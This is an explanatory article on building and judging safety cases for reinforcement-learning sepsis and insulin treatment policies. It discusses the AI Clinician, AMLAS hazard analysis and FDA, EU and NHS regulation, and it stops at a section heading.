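# Making and judging a safety case for reinforcement-learning treatment policies in medicine

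## Learned treatment policies and the case for their safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of past actions which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time. In medicine the actions are treatments, and the program learns a treatment policy, a rule that chooses a treatment based on a summary of the patient's condition and chooses again when the condition changes. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) lists applications to fluid dosing in sepsis, chemotherapy, mechanical ventilation and insulin delivery. Such a policy also has to be safe enough to use on patients. Many industries address questions of safety with a safety case, which is an argument supported by evidence.

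Much of the medical research concerns sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure falls, and doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and start a vasopressor if shock persists. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments, and a single pressure target no longer seems right for every patient. This uncertainty attracts researchers to sepsis but also makes their work hard to check. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023),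 in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, point out that a diagnosis can be checked against a gold standard, but there is none for managing blood pressure in sepsis.

### One patient and three decisions

An invented patient, a woman of 68 who weighs 70 kg, has sepsis from pneumonia. Her doctors review her fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. At 08:00 her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg and her lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, is 4.1 mmol/L. They give a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. At noon her pressure is only 61 and she needs more oxygen. Another litre might raise her pressure, but it could also end up in her lungs. They give 250 mL and start noradrenaline, a vasopressor, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At 16:00 her pressure is 69 and her lactate 2.4, so they give 100 mL and halve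 the noradrenaline. She recovers and is alive 90 days later.

Each set of measurements is a *state*, and each pair of doses is an *action*. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens after each action. Suppose it is zero after the first two decisions and, to keep the example short, +100 for her survival immediately after the third. Had she died, the third reward would have been −100. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is her *trajectory*. A *policy* is any rule that gives an action for every state. The doctors follow an unwritten policy, which researchers call the *behaviour policy* because it produced the recorded data.

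The +100 comes at the end and doesn't show which of the three decisions earned it. The early litre may have helped, or it may have harmed her and the noradrenaline made up for it. One patient's data can't show which, so a learning algorithm tries to work it out by comparing thousands of trajectories that pass through similar states and then diverge.

### Value and the Markov decision process

To compare trajectories the algorithm adds up their rewards, and it counts later rewards slightly less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99 the patient's total, seen from 08:00, is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. Had she died it would have been −98.01. If a policy kept 80 of every 100 such patients alive, its average total would be 0.8 × 98.01 − 0.2 × 98.01, or about 58.8. That average is the policy's *value*. In general, for a policy π,

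$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

where *r*₁ is the reward that follows the first decision, *r*₂ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expectation, an average over all the trajectories that could unfold if the policy chose the treatments, each weighted by its probability.

The model behind this formula is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function, the discount factor, and a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that a patient in state *s* who receives action *a* moves next to state *s′*. The value of a single action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. In every state, an optimal policy takes the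 action with the highest *Q* under that same policy.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This is true in a board game but only approximate in intensive care, because the record captures only part of the patient's condition. A patient with a blood pressure of 61 could be short of fluid or have a failing heart, and the two conditions need different treatment. The partially observable Markov decision process is a richer model for such cases, in which the program receives observations but never the true state.

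### Why the learning happens on old records

A program that learned sepsis treatment by trial and error would have to try harmful doses on patients. Frost and colleagues write that nobody could justify this risk outside a formal trial. Medical researchers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the records of patients clinicians have already treated.

The drawback is that each record shows the result of only one course of treatment. No database records what would have happened to the woman with pneumonia if she had received a second litre of fluid at noon. The algorithm has to infer this from similar patients who did receive one, and their doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for giving it.

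The 2022 editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* notes that a risk predictor identifies patients in danger of dying but gives no guidance on how to reduce the danger, a gap that reinforcement learning is meant to fill. A predictor is much easier to check than a treatment policy, however. If it gives a 30 per cent risk of death to a thousand past patients, anyone can count whether about 300 of them died. There is no such count for a policy that would have treated those patients differently, because their records don't show what would have happened under it.

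A policy also changes the patient states it must later treat. Suppose a policy starts noradrenaline at 08:00 and withholds most of the fluid. By noon the woman has a normal blood pressure, but she is on a vasopressor and has had very little fluid. That combination may be rare in the records because doctors seldom treated anyone that way. The policy must now choose a dose where it has the least data, and its choice may move her into a state that is even rarer in the records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats staying accurate in the states a policy's own actions produce as a harder form of generalisation than keeping a predictor accurate in a new population. More of a policy remains untested the further it departs from past practice.

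### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the policy that much of the later sepsis work has reused or criticized. Every part of the method is easy to inspect, though it is eight years old and researchers now have more elaborate algorithms.

The team took 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital from the public MIMIC-III database. For each admission they extracted 48 variables (vital signs, laboratory values, demographics, treatments) over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and divided the record into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and the group's number was the state. Two extra states, death and discharge, end a trajectory. The actions were the 25 combinations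 of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. For each treatment, one level was no dose and the other four were the quartiles of the doses clinicians had given. The invented patient's noon treatment would fall in the fourth level for fluid (180 to 530 mL in four hours) and the third for vasopressor. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

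They then estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If 200 patients in some state received a given combination and 30 of them moved to a particular next state, the estimated probability is 0.15. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only among treatments with some record of use. They found the policy with an algorithm called policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, computes the value of every action in every state, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes. The team did this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, using survival to hospital discharge in place of 90-day survival.

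On that second database, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. They gave vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time, so much of what it proposed departed from common practice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because very sick patients tend both to receive extreme doses and to die, whatever the policy's merits.

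On a scale from −100 to +100, the estimate of 84.5 corresponds to about 92 of every 100 patients surviving, leaving discounting aside. In the second database, about 84 of every 100 survived to leave hospital. The estimate therefore implies that different doses of two familiar treatments would prevent roughly half of the deaths, or more than half with discounting. According to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality. The estimate could still be right, but old records alone are weak evidence for such a large effect.

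Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics about five months later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They called the policy a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly. They defended rewarding long-term survival and ignoring blood pressure because earlier trials gave reason to think that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen survival. They conceded that the four-hour step was coarse but defended it as a compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. As evidence of caution, they reported that clinicians had chosen the policy's preferred action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had therefore chosen that action at most 5 per cent of the time.

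### What a safety case is

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The argument breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the AI Clinician, the top claim might be that its doses are safe when shown on a screen as advice to a senior doctor in one named unit. The smaller claims would cover the data, the policy's behaviour, the doctor's ability to catch a bad dose, and hazards such as untreated low blood pressure.

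By definition, a safety case covers a particular application in a particular environment. A policy that advises a doctor and the same policy connected to an infusion pump are two applications, so they need separate safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the importance of the environment with models that predict death among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These models are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds. Hawkins and colleagues wrote their guidance mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and they suggest only that reinforcement learning "may also benefit", especially from the parts on safety requirements and data.

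The AI Clinician's benchmark score of 84.5 comes from one method applied to one set of records. It does not measure what happens when a laboratory result arrives late or when a tired doctor accepts a dose without reading it. The score can support one of the smaller claims in a safety case, provided that somebody also argues that the method is sound.

A trial result is not a safety case either, although it is much better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing policy on 16 hospital patients. Mean daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from being in hospital under close care. Zero severe episodes among 16 patients is also compatible, at the usual 95 per cent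 level, with a true rate as high as about 17 per cent. A safety case that cited this trial would need other evidence that severe low glucose is rare, and an argument for why the result should hold on another ward.

### How far the evidence has got

Zhao arranges the evidence that a policy needs on a ladder of six rungs. *Formulation* covers whether the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense, and *identification* covers whether the historical data can support the comparison. *Estimation* gives the policy's estimated value, with its uncertainty. *Stress testing* is a search for plausible changes under which the policy fails, the *prospective study* tests it in a working hospital, and *lifecycle* evidence shows whether the benefit lasts after deployment. Higher rungs depend on lower ones and do not replace them. The ladder is one author's proposal, in a preprint of September 2026, and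 has no regulatory force, but it makes it easy to see which rung a given policy has reached. The 2018 AI Clinician had reached estimation, with open questions about identification.

Most of its successors are at the same stage of evaluation. As background to an experiment, Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care from 2016 to 2026. In 45 of them, researchers evaluated the policy only on past records. Two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people. The count excludes policies that learn while in use, such as phone programs that adapt their prompts to encourage exercise. Zhao notes that studies of these mobile programs randomise more often, but that they often measure a short-term behavioural response rather than a lasting effect on health.

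The insulin trial by Wang and colleagues is one of the three. The other two tested a controller for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. None of the three concerned sepsis. Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician as still under way in 2023.

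## Deciding what the policy may do and which rules apply

Each use of a policy needs its own safety case, so the developer must first decide how much authority the policy will have. The same table of states and doses could stay in a research database, appear on a doctor's screen or set the rate of an infusion pump. That choice determines who can catch a bad dose and how quickly it reaches the patient.

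### Four levels of authority

| Authority | Who can catch an error | How fast harm can follow | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output, which nobody treating patients sees | The researchers | Only if someone later changes practice because of the results | Sound data and methods |
| Advice with time for review | The doctor, who can examine the patient and the reasons for the dose | Minutes after accepting a bad vasopressor dose, hours for surplus fluid | The policy's performance, plus evidence that doctors reject bad doses |
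| Advice under time pressure | The same doctor, with little time to check | Minutes | A much lower error rate in the policy itself, and tests with doctors in realistic emergencies |
| Automatic control of a pump or ventilator | Dose limits and alarms, then whoever answers the alarm | Minutes, perhaps before anyone notices | Tests of the complete device, including sensor faults and the handover to staff, and a trial in patients |

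As an invented example, suppose a policy gives advice six times a day and proposes a harmful dose once in every 200 decisions. If doctors with time to think stop nine of every ten harmful doses, about 3 reach patients per 1,000 patient-days. If hurried doctors stop only half, about 15 do. A pump that reset the dose every minute would make 1,440 decisions a day, and at the same error rate about seven would be harmful, before any dose limit was applied. The pump figure is crude because real errors would cluster. Even so, a hospital might tolerate an error rate in an adviser whose doses doctors review that would be unacceptable in a pump.

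The two kinds of advice can come from the same software. At noon the invented patient's pressure was 61, and her doctors had time to consider whether her lungs could take more fluid. If it had suddenly dropped to 45, they would have had to act on a suggested dose before reading the reasons for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discusses this problem in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. They may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared, and urgency makes both errors more likely.

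### Writing down the intended use

The developer sets the policy's level of authority, along with much else, in a statement of intended use. The statement for a vasopressor adviser might read as follows.

> The adviser suggests noradrenaline infusion rates to doctors trained in intensive care. It is for patients aged 18 or over with septic shock, in the general intensive care unit of one named hospital, who have a continuous arterial pressure line and have completed initial fluid treatment. Every four hours it reads mean arterial pressure, heart rate, lactate, urine output and the current noradrenaline rate from the electronic record. It shows up to three rates between 0 and 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, ranked by estimated value, and flags any missing or outdated input. It does not advise on fluid or other drugs, and does not connect to a pump. Doctors must not use it in pregnancy,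 in shock caused mainly by heart failure, or when they need to change the dose before they can review the advice.

Each clause limits what the developer can later claim. The statement would not have covered the woman with pneumonia at 08:00, when her doctors were still giving the initial fluid, so results from patients at that stage don't count towards the case. A study of all sepsis admissions doesn't count either, unless the researchers report results for septic shock separately. The AI Clinician's estimated value is also of little use, because nobody knows how well that policy's vasopressor doses would work when doctors choose the fluid.

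Existing products have similar limits. Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, a program from Edwards Lifesciences, suggests when to give fluid. It is restricted to surgical patients aged 18 or over who need advanced monitoring of their circulation, according to Innolitics' *Acumen Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) Software Feature*. A hospital that used it for sepsis on a medical ward would need new evidence.

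Excluding emergencies makes the vasopressor adviser easier to defend but less useful, because an emergency may be when a doctor most wants help. The developer also has to make the exclusion work in practice, because a doctor whose patient is deteriorating may look at the screen despite the manual's instructions.

### When advice counts as a medical device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes advisory software from American device regulation if the software meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring instruments. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decision with recommendations. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the software.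 The FDA's guidance on how it interprets these criteria is not legally binding, although the Act is.

The vasopressor adviser would probably fail the criterion on signals and patterns. The FDA treats a single blood pressure result as ordinary information but repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of a pattern include hourly heart rate and oxygen readings taken from a patient's record. The agency acknowledges a continuum between one reading and a continuous stream, so a developer who used only one reading every four hours could at least argue that the adviser meets the criterion.

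The form of the output also affects which rules apply. The FDA considers a ranked list of options to support the doctor's judgment, but a specific treatment instruction to direct it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met, but doctors disagree too much about sepsis for that exception to help often. A reinforcement-learning policy can easily produce a list because the algorithm has already estimated a value for every dose. Showing the top three doses instead of only the top one could therefore change whether the software counts as supporting the doctor's judgment, without changing the learned policy.

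Independent review is harder to provide. The FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it learned from and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the screen show the relevant patient information, including which inputs are missing. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It counts as a device partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced the suggestion. A doctor can check advice based on a guideline by reading the guideline. But a dose recommended by a learned policy is based on an estimate that this dose, followed by the policy's later doses, leads to the best outcome, and nobody can check that estimate at the bedside. Showing which inputs most influenced the choice would help only if that explanation were accurate.

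The FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Until this year, the agency also applied a time test under the criterion on recommendations. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency dropped that test but still considers time pressure under the review criterion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

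In the FDA's examples, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and offers several options for intravenous fluid can stay outside device regulation. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Software that advises on vasopressors for patients in shock looks much closer to the sepsis alarm than to the fluid software, even with emergencies excluded.

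### What the device rules ask for

A treatment policy that counts as a medical device is subject to oversight, and the FDA has already authorised a device with a task close to sepsis dosing. In November 2020 it authorised Acumen and created a new device type for it, the "adjunctive open loop fluid therapy recommender". "Open loop" means that a person carries out the treatment. In the final order, published in the Federal Register (2024), the FDA put the type in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and described it as "not intended to independently direct therapy". The agency named fluid overload and missed or inappropriate treatment as risks, and attributed both to over-reliance on faulty recommendations. A developer must validate the algorithm on an independent data set, test it clinically in representative patients, measure how input errors change the advice, assess usability and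 build in safeguards against fluid overload.

These requirements also make sense for a vasopressor adviser, but the device type covers software that predicts a patient's response to fluid. Another class II type, described in AGORA's *Adjunctive hemodynamic indicator with decision point*, monitors the circulation and notifies staff at a clinically meaningful moment. Neither description mentions choosing vasopressor doses. A new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, unless the FDA finds it equivalent to an existing device or grants a request for a lower class. Edwards waited about 17 months for a decision on its request.

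If the policy controls the pump, different guidance applies, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, such as ventilators that change the oxygen supply and systems that adjust fluid or vasoactive drugs in response to blood pressure. The FDA recommends limits on the dose, the total given over time and how fast the dose can change. It also recommends a *fallback mode*, a safe way of operating after a fault. For instance, if a pressure sensor comes loose, the pump might continue at a preset rate while it alerts the nurse and displays how much it has given so far.

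One of the agency's warnings applies especially to sepsis. A controller can keep a patient's blood pressure normal by steadily raising the vasopressor, so the pressure alarm stays silent while the patient gets worse. Without the controller, a nurse would have heard the alarm or noticed the rising dose. The screen has to show the dose history as well as the pressure. The agency also warns developers about taking a rule from a study with hourly dose changes and building a device that applies it more often. The problem would be worse for a policy learned from four-hour blocks and connected to a pump that updates every minute.

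A policy like the AI Clinician doesn't fit this guidance well. The FDA defines a closed-loop device as one that adjusts or maintains a physiological variable, and it recommends performance measures such as how quickly the variable settles and how far it overshoots. The AI Clinician has no target blood pressure. Engineers could add one and test how well the device holds it, but the tests wouldn't show whether the target was right for the patient. The agency also says the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks developers to describe the model and its training and to discuss their designs and test plans with its staff.

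### When the policy keeps learning

A developer may want to retrain the policy as new records arrive. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a developer seek approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. The 2024 edition divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and its examples include software for ventilator settings.

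For the vasopressor adviser, a plan might allow yearly retraining on records from the same unit, with the inputs and the maximum dose unchanged. It could require doctors to review every state in which the recommended dose changed by more than one level. This is manageable because each version stays fixed while people test it. If the policy instead updated itself after every patient, the version that treated the tenth patient might differ from the one the developer had tested.

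Retraining also uses evidence that the adviser has helped shape, because once doctors follow it, their new records partly reflect its advice. If it discourages high doses that would have helped, those doses become rare, and the next version has less data from which to learn their benefit. Ordinary accuracy checks on the new records could miss this problem.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions starts in class IIa and rises to class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so the adviser would probably be in class III. Rule 22 puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III too. Letting the policy control the pump directly may therefore leave its European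 class unchanged, although the developer would need much more evidence.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. Developers can't wait until then, because the Medical Device Regulation already applies. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, a problem similar to the retraining problem above.

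England is unusual in requiring a safety case. Two NHS standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it, each require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, overseen by a registered clinician. A hospital can't adopt the manufacturer's argument unchanged, because its staffing and equipment may differ from what the manufacturer assumed.

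None of these American, European or English rules sets a specific test for a learned policy whose doses change the patient states it must treat next. They call for clinical evidence and risk management only in general terms, so the developer has to argue that an estimate from old records, or a trial of a given length, is enough evidence for a whole course of treatment.

### Who answers for harm

If a doctor accepts a dose from the adviser and it harms the patient, the wording of the rules suggests that the doctor is responsible, because the doctor was supposed to use independent judgment. *Artificial intelligence in health care* challenges this as an account of moral accountability, and leaves legal liability aside. Many philosophers hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. The doctor controls whether to accept the dose, but not how the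 software arrived at it, and often can't find out. A heavy workload may also pressure the doctor to accept.

According to the paper, the software adds little if doctors work out their own answer first, but doctors who accept its answer without doing so have even less control and understanding. This dilemma is less severe when there is time for review, because a doctor who has already chosen a dose can still learn from advice that differs, as from a colleague's second opinion. Under time pressure, doctors can't compare answers in this way, and it becomes hard to justify placing all the blame on them.

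The paper proposes including developers and safety engineers when judging who is accountable. According to the paper, they don't fully meet the two conditions either, because nobody can specify every clinical situation in advance. But the developer chose the reward and the hospital chose where to use the policy, and both had more time to think than the doctor at the bedside.

The developer can also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts decide whether software was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

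## Turning hazards into safety requirements and an argument

The developer has to work out with clinicians what counts as a safe noradrenaline dose, write it down in a testable form, and argue that a policy that passes the tests is safe enough to use.

### From hazard to requirement

The first step is a hazard analysis, a systematic search for situations in which the policy could contribute to harm. In one common technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who know the job take each output of the system, apply guide words such as "none", "more", "less" and "late", and ask what would happen to the patient. The vasopressor adviser's output is a noradrenaline rate. "None" would leave the patient's low blood pressure untreated until her organs failed. "More" would raise her blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. "Late" would give her a rate that suited her two hours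 ago, because it was based on a two-hour-old pressure reading.

Some hazards arise only from a sequence of doses. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simplified sepsis model for comparing learning algorithms, points out that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. A policy that bases each dose only on the current state may make many such changes. Rates of 0.05 and 0.40 micrograms per kilogram per minute can each be reasonable, but switching between them every four hours is dangerous.

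Each hazard then needs a requirement. For the adviser, three invented ones might be:

- If mean arterial pressure is below 60 mmHg and the patient is on no vasopressor, the top-ranked rate is above zero.
- No suggested rate differs from the current rate by more than 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute.
- If the latest pressure reading is more than 15 minutes old, the adviser shows no rate.

The numbers are clinical judgments, and each involves a trade-off. Raising the first threshold to the traditional target of 65 would catch more neglected patients but would also rule out decisions that doctors make for good reasons. The limit on changes suits an advisory system that doctors may not use in emergencies. In a pump, the same limit could keep the dose too low while a patient's blood pressure collapsed.

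The developer also has to decide how often the policy may break a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the acceptable level of risk from an existing system, from published standards, or from experts and users. In sepsis, the obvious existing system is treatment by doctors. But Prasad, Reisner and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling of Usual Care*, call usual practice in starting vasopressors "ill-defined", and they had to build a statistical model of it from 589 patients in one emergency department. A requirement that the policy do no worse than doctors is therefore too vague unless the developer specifies which doctors and how they treat.

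### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, organises this work for a machine-learning component, which here is the learned policy and the computer it runs on. It has six stages, each ending with a piece of argument that follows a template and cites the documents from that stage. Together, these pieces form the component's safety case. Hawkins and colleagues draw the templates in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams in which claims branch into smaller claims supported by evidence, with assumptions and justifications attached at the side.

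In the first stage, *scoping*, the team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which of the system's safety requirements the policy must meet. A doctor who checks each dose can help meet the system's requirements, provided the team allows for the doctor's tendency to trust the recommendations on the screen. The team writes the requirements at this stage without mentioning machine learning. For example, one might be that the adviser must not encourage doctors to leave low blood pressure untreated.

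The second stage translates these requirements into *machine-learning safety requirements* that a developer can measure. In one of the York examples, a car must locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away. This becomes a requirement that the box the software draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which means performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as a noisy pressure signal. Experts review the translation, or the team tests it by simulating a system that meets every requirement and looking for harm that still occurs.

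The third stage is *data management*. The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure predictor whose training patients were 93.6 per cent male. The team then assembles separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. The fourth stage is *model learning*, in which developers train several candidates, compare them on the internal test data, and record the reasons for their choices.

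The developers never see the verification data. In the fifth stage, *model verification*, people independent of the developers use this data to try to make the chosen model fail, or they prove mathematically that the model has a required property. Every requirement needs at least one such check. In the sixth stage, *deployment*, the team connects the model to the real system and tests the combination in realistic scenarios. The team also plans how to respond to wrong outputs and monitors whether its assumptions still hold.

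A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one, but no stage checks the hazard analysis. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as an input and records the assumption that they are correct, which the wider system's safety case has to support. If the HAZOP group never thought of abrupt dose changes, a policy could pass all six stages and still change doses abruptly.

### Sequences and plans

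In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to policies as AMLAS-RL. They argue that a single action in a single state is hard to call safe or unsafe because developers usually don't know how states and actions relate, which is why they are using reinforcement learning. The requirements should therefore cover sequences of steps. For example, withholding noradrenaline at a pressure of 61 may be sensible at one review but neglectful at four in a row, so a requirement could limit how many consecutive reviews a patient spends below 65.

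The other main change is to the data stage. A policy that learns by trial and error produces its own data, so AMLAS-RL replaces the three data sets with three plans. The training plan names the simulator and describes how each practice run starts and ends and what the team will record. The internal test plan is for the developers, while the verification plan is written by an independent team that doesn't share it with them. The four data properties apply mostly to the simulator, which must behave like the real world and cover the situations the policy will meet.

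Sepsis policies need parts of both versions. They learn from fixed records, so the original data sets are still necessary. But those records can't show whether a patient would have stayed below 65 for four reviews under the new policy, so testing such a requirement also calls for a simulator or a prospective study.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle, not a medical system. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2 per cent, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.6 per cent, so they judged that it met the requirements. The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials, but then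 ran 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. In those trials, success fell to 57.6 per cent and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

The targeted test was worth doing, but the teams passed some results in the demonstration too easily. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 per cent, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60 per cent minimum. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the teams compared it with an average, which can stay below 20 even if many missions exceed 20. The same mistake in a hospital would let a policy pass even if it left some patients in shock for a day, as long as the average patient recovered quickly.

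The formal version of the requirements also contains a mistake. The vehicle's state uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed properties swap them. Taken literally, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results suggest that the team computed the intended properties, but an error like this shows why AMLAS calls for a written justification whenever someone translates a requirement into mathematics.

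### The AI Clinician's four hazardous scenarios

In the fullest medical example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, leaving out data management and testing in a hospital. The team, which included three of the policy's creators, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four scenarios that cover too little and too much of each treatment. Two of these use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the patient's body.

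| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Data points with this condition | Clinicians gave the hazardous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL per hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
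| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The team compared the clinicians' recorded treatments with what the AI Clinician would have recommended at the same moments. The policy made significantly fewer hazardous choices in scenarios A, B and D, over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, and there was no significant difference in scenario C. Over all 984,269 data points, clinicians made a hazardous choice 21,489 times and the original policy 20,079 times, about 7 per cent fewer. (The four clinician counts in the table add up to 22,489. Data points that meet two scenarios at once could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say so.)

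The significance tests assume that all data points are independent, but successive readings from one patient are not, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the tests. The comparison also covers only the states that patients reached under the clinicians' treatment, not those that the policy's own doses would have led to.

It is also unclear how many of the clinicians' choices were mistakes. Clinicians gave almost no treatment in more than half of the cases of very low pressure, which seems too often for neglect to be the only explanation. Festor and colleagues trained a second model to predict when clinicians would make a hazardous choice. In scenario A, such choices were more common when the patient had less organ failure, low lactate and no sedation, so doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably dying, and their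 doctors had stopped trying to raise the pressure, although the team had tried to exclude such cases. In scenario B, a doctor may deliberately keep the pressure high after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage. A policy that avoids these choices looks safer when hazardous choices are counted, but it may be overruling good decisions whose reasons are missing from the records.

The four scenarios also leave out many hazards. One, which Festor and colleagues mention, is giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Another is changing the vasopressor dose abruptly, which the scenarios can't capture because each covers a single moment. The thresholds are lenient too. The invented patient with pneumonia had a blood pressure of 58 at 08:00, yet a policy that gave her nothing would not have counted as hazardous.

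### What a 30-point penalty does

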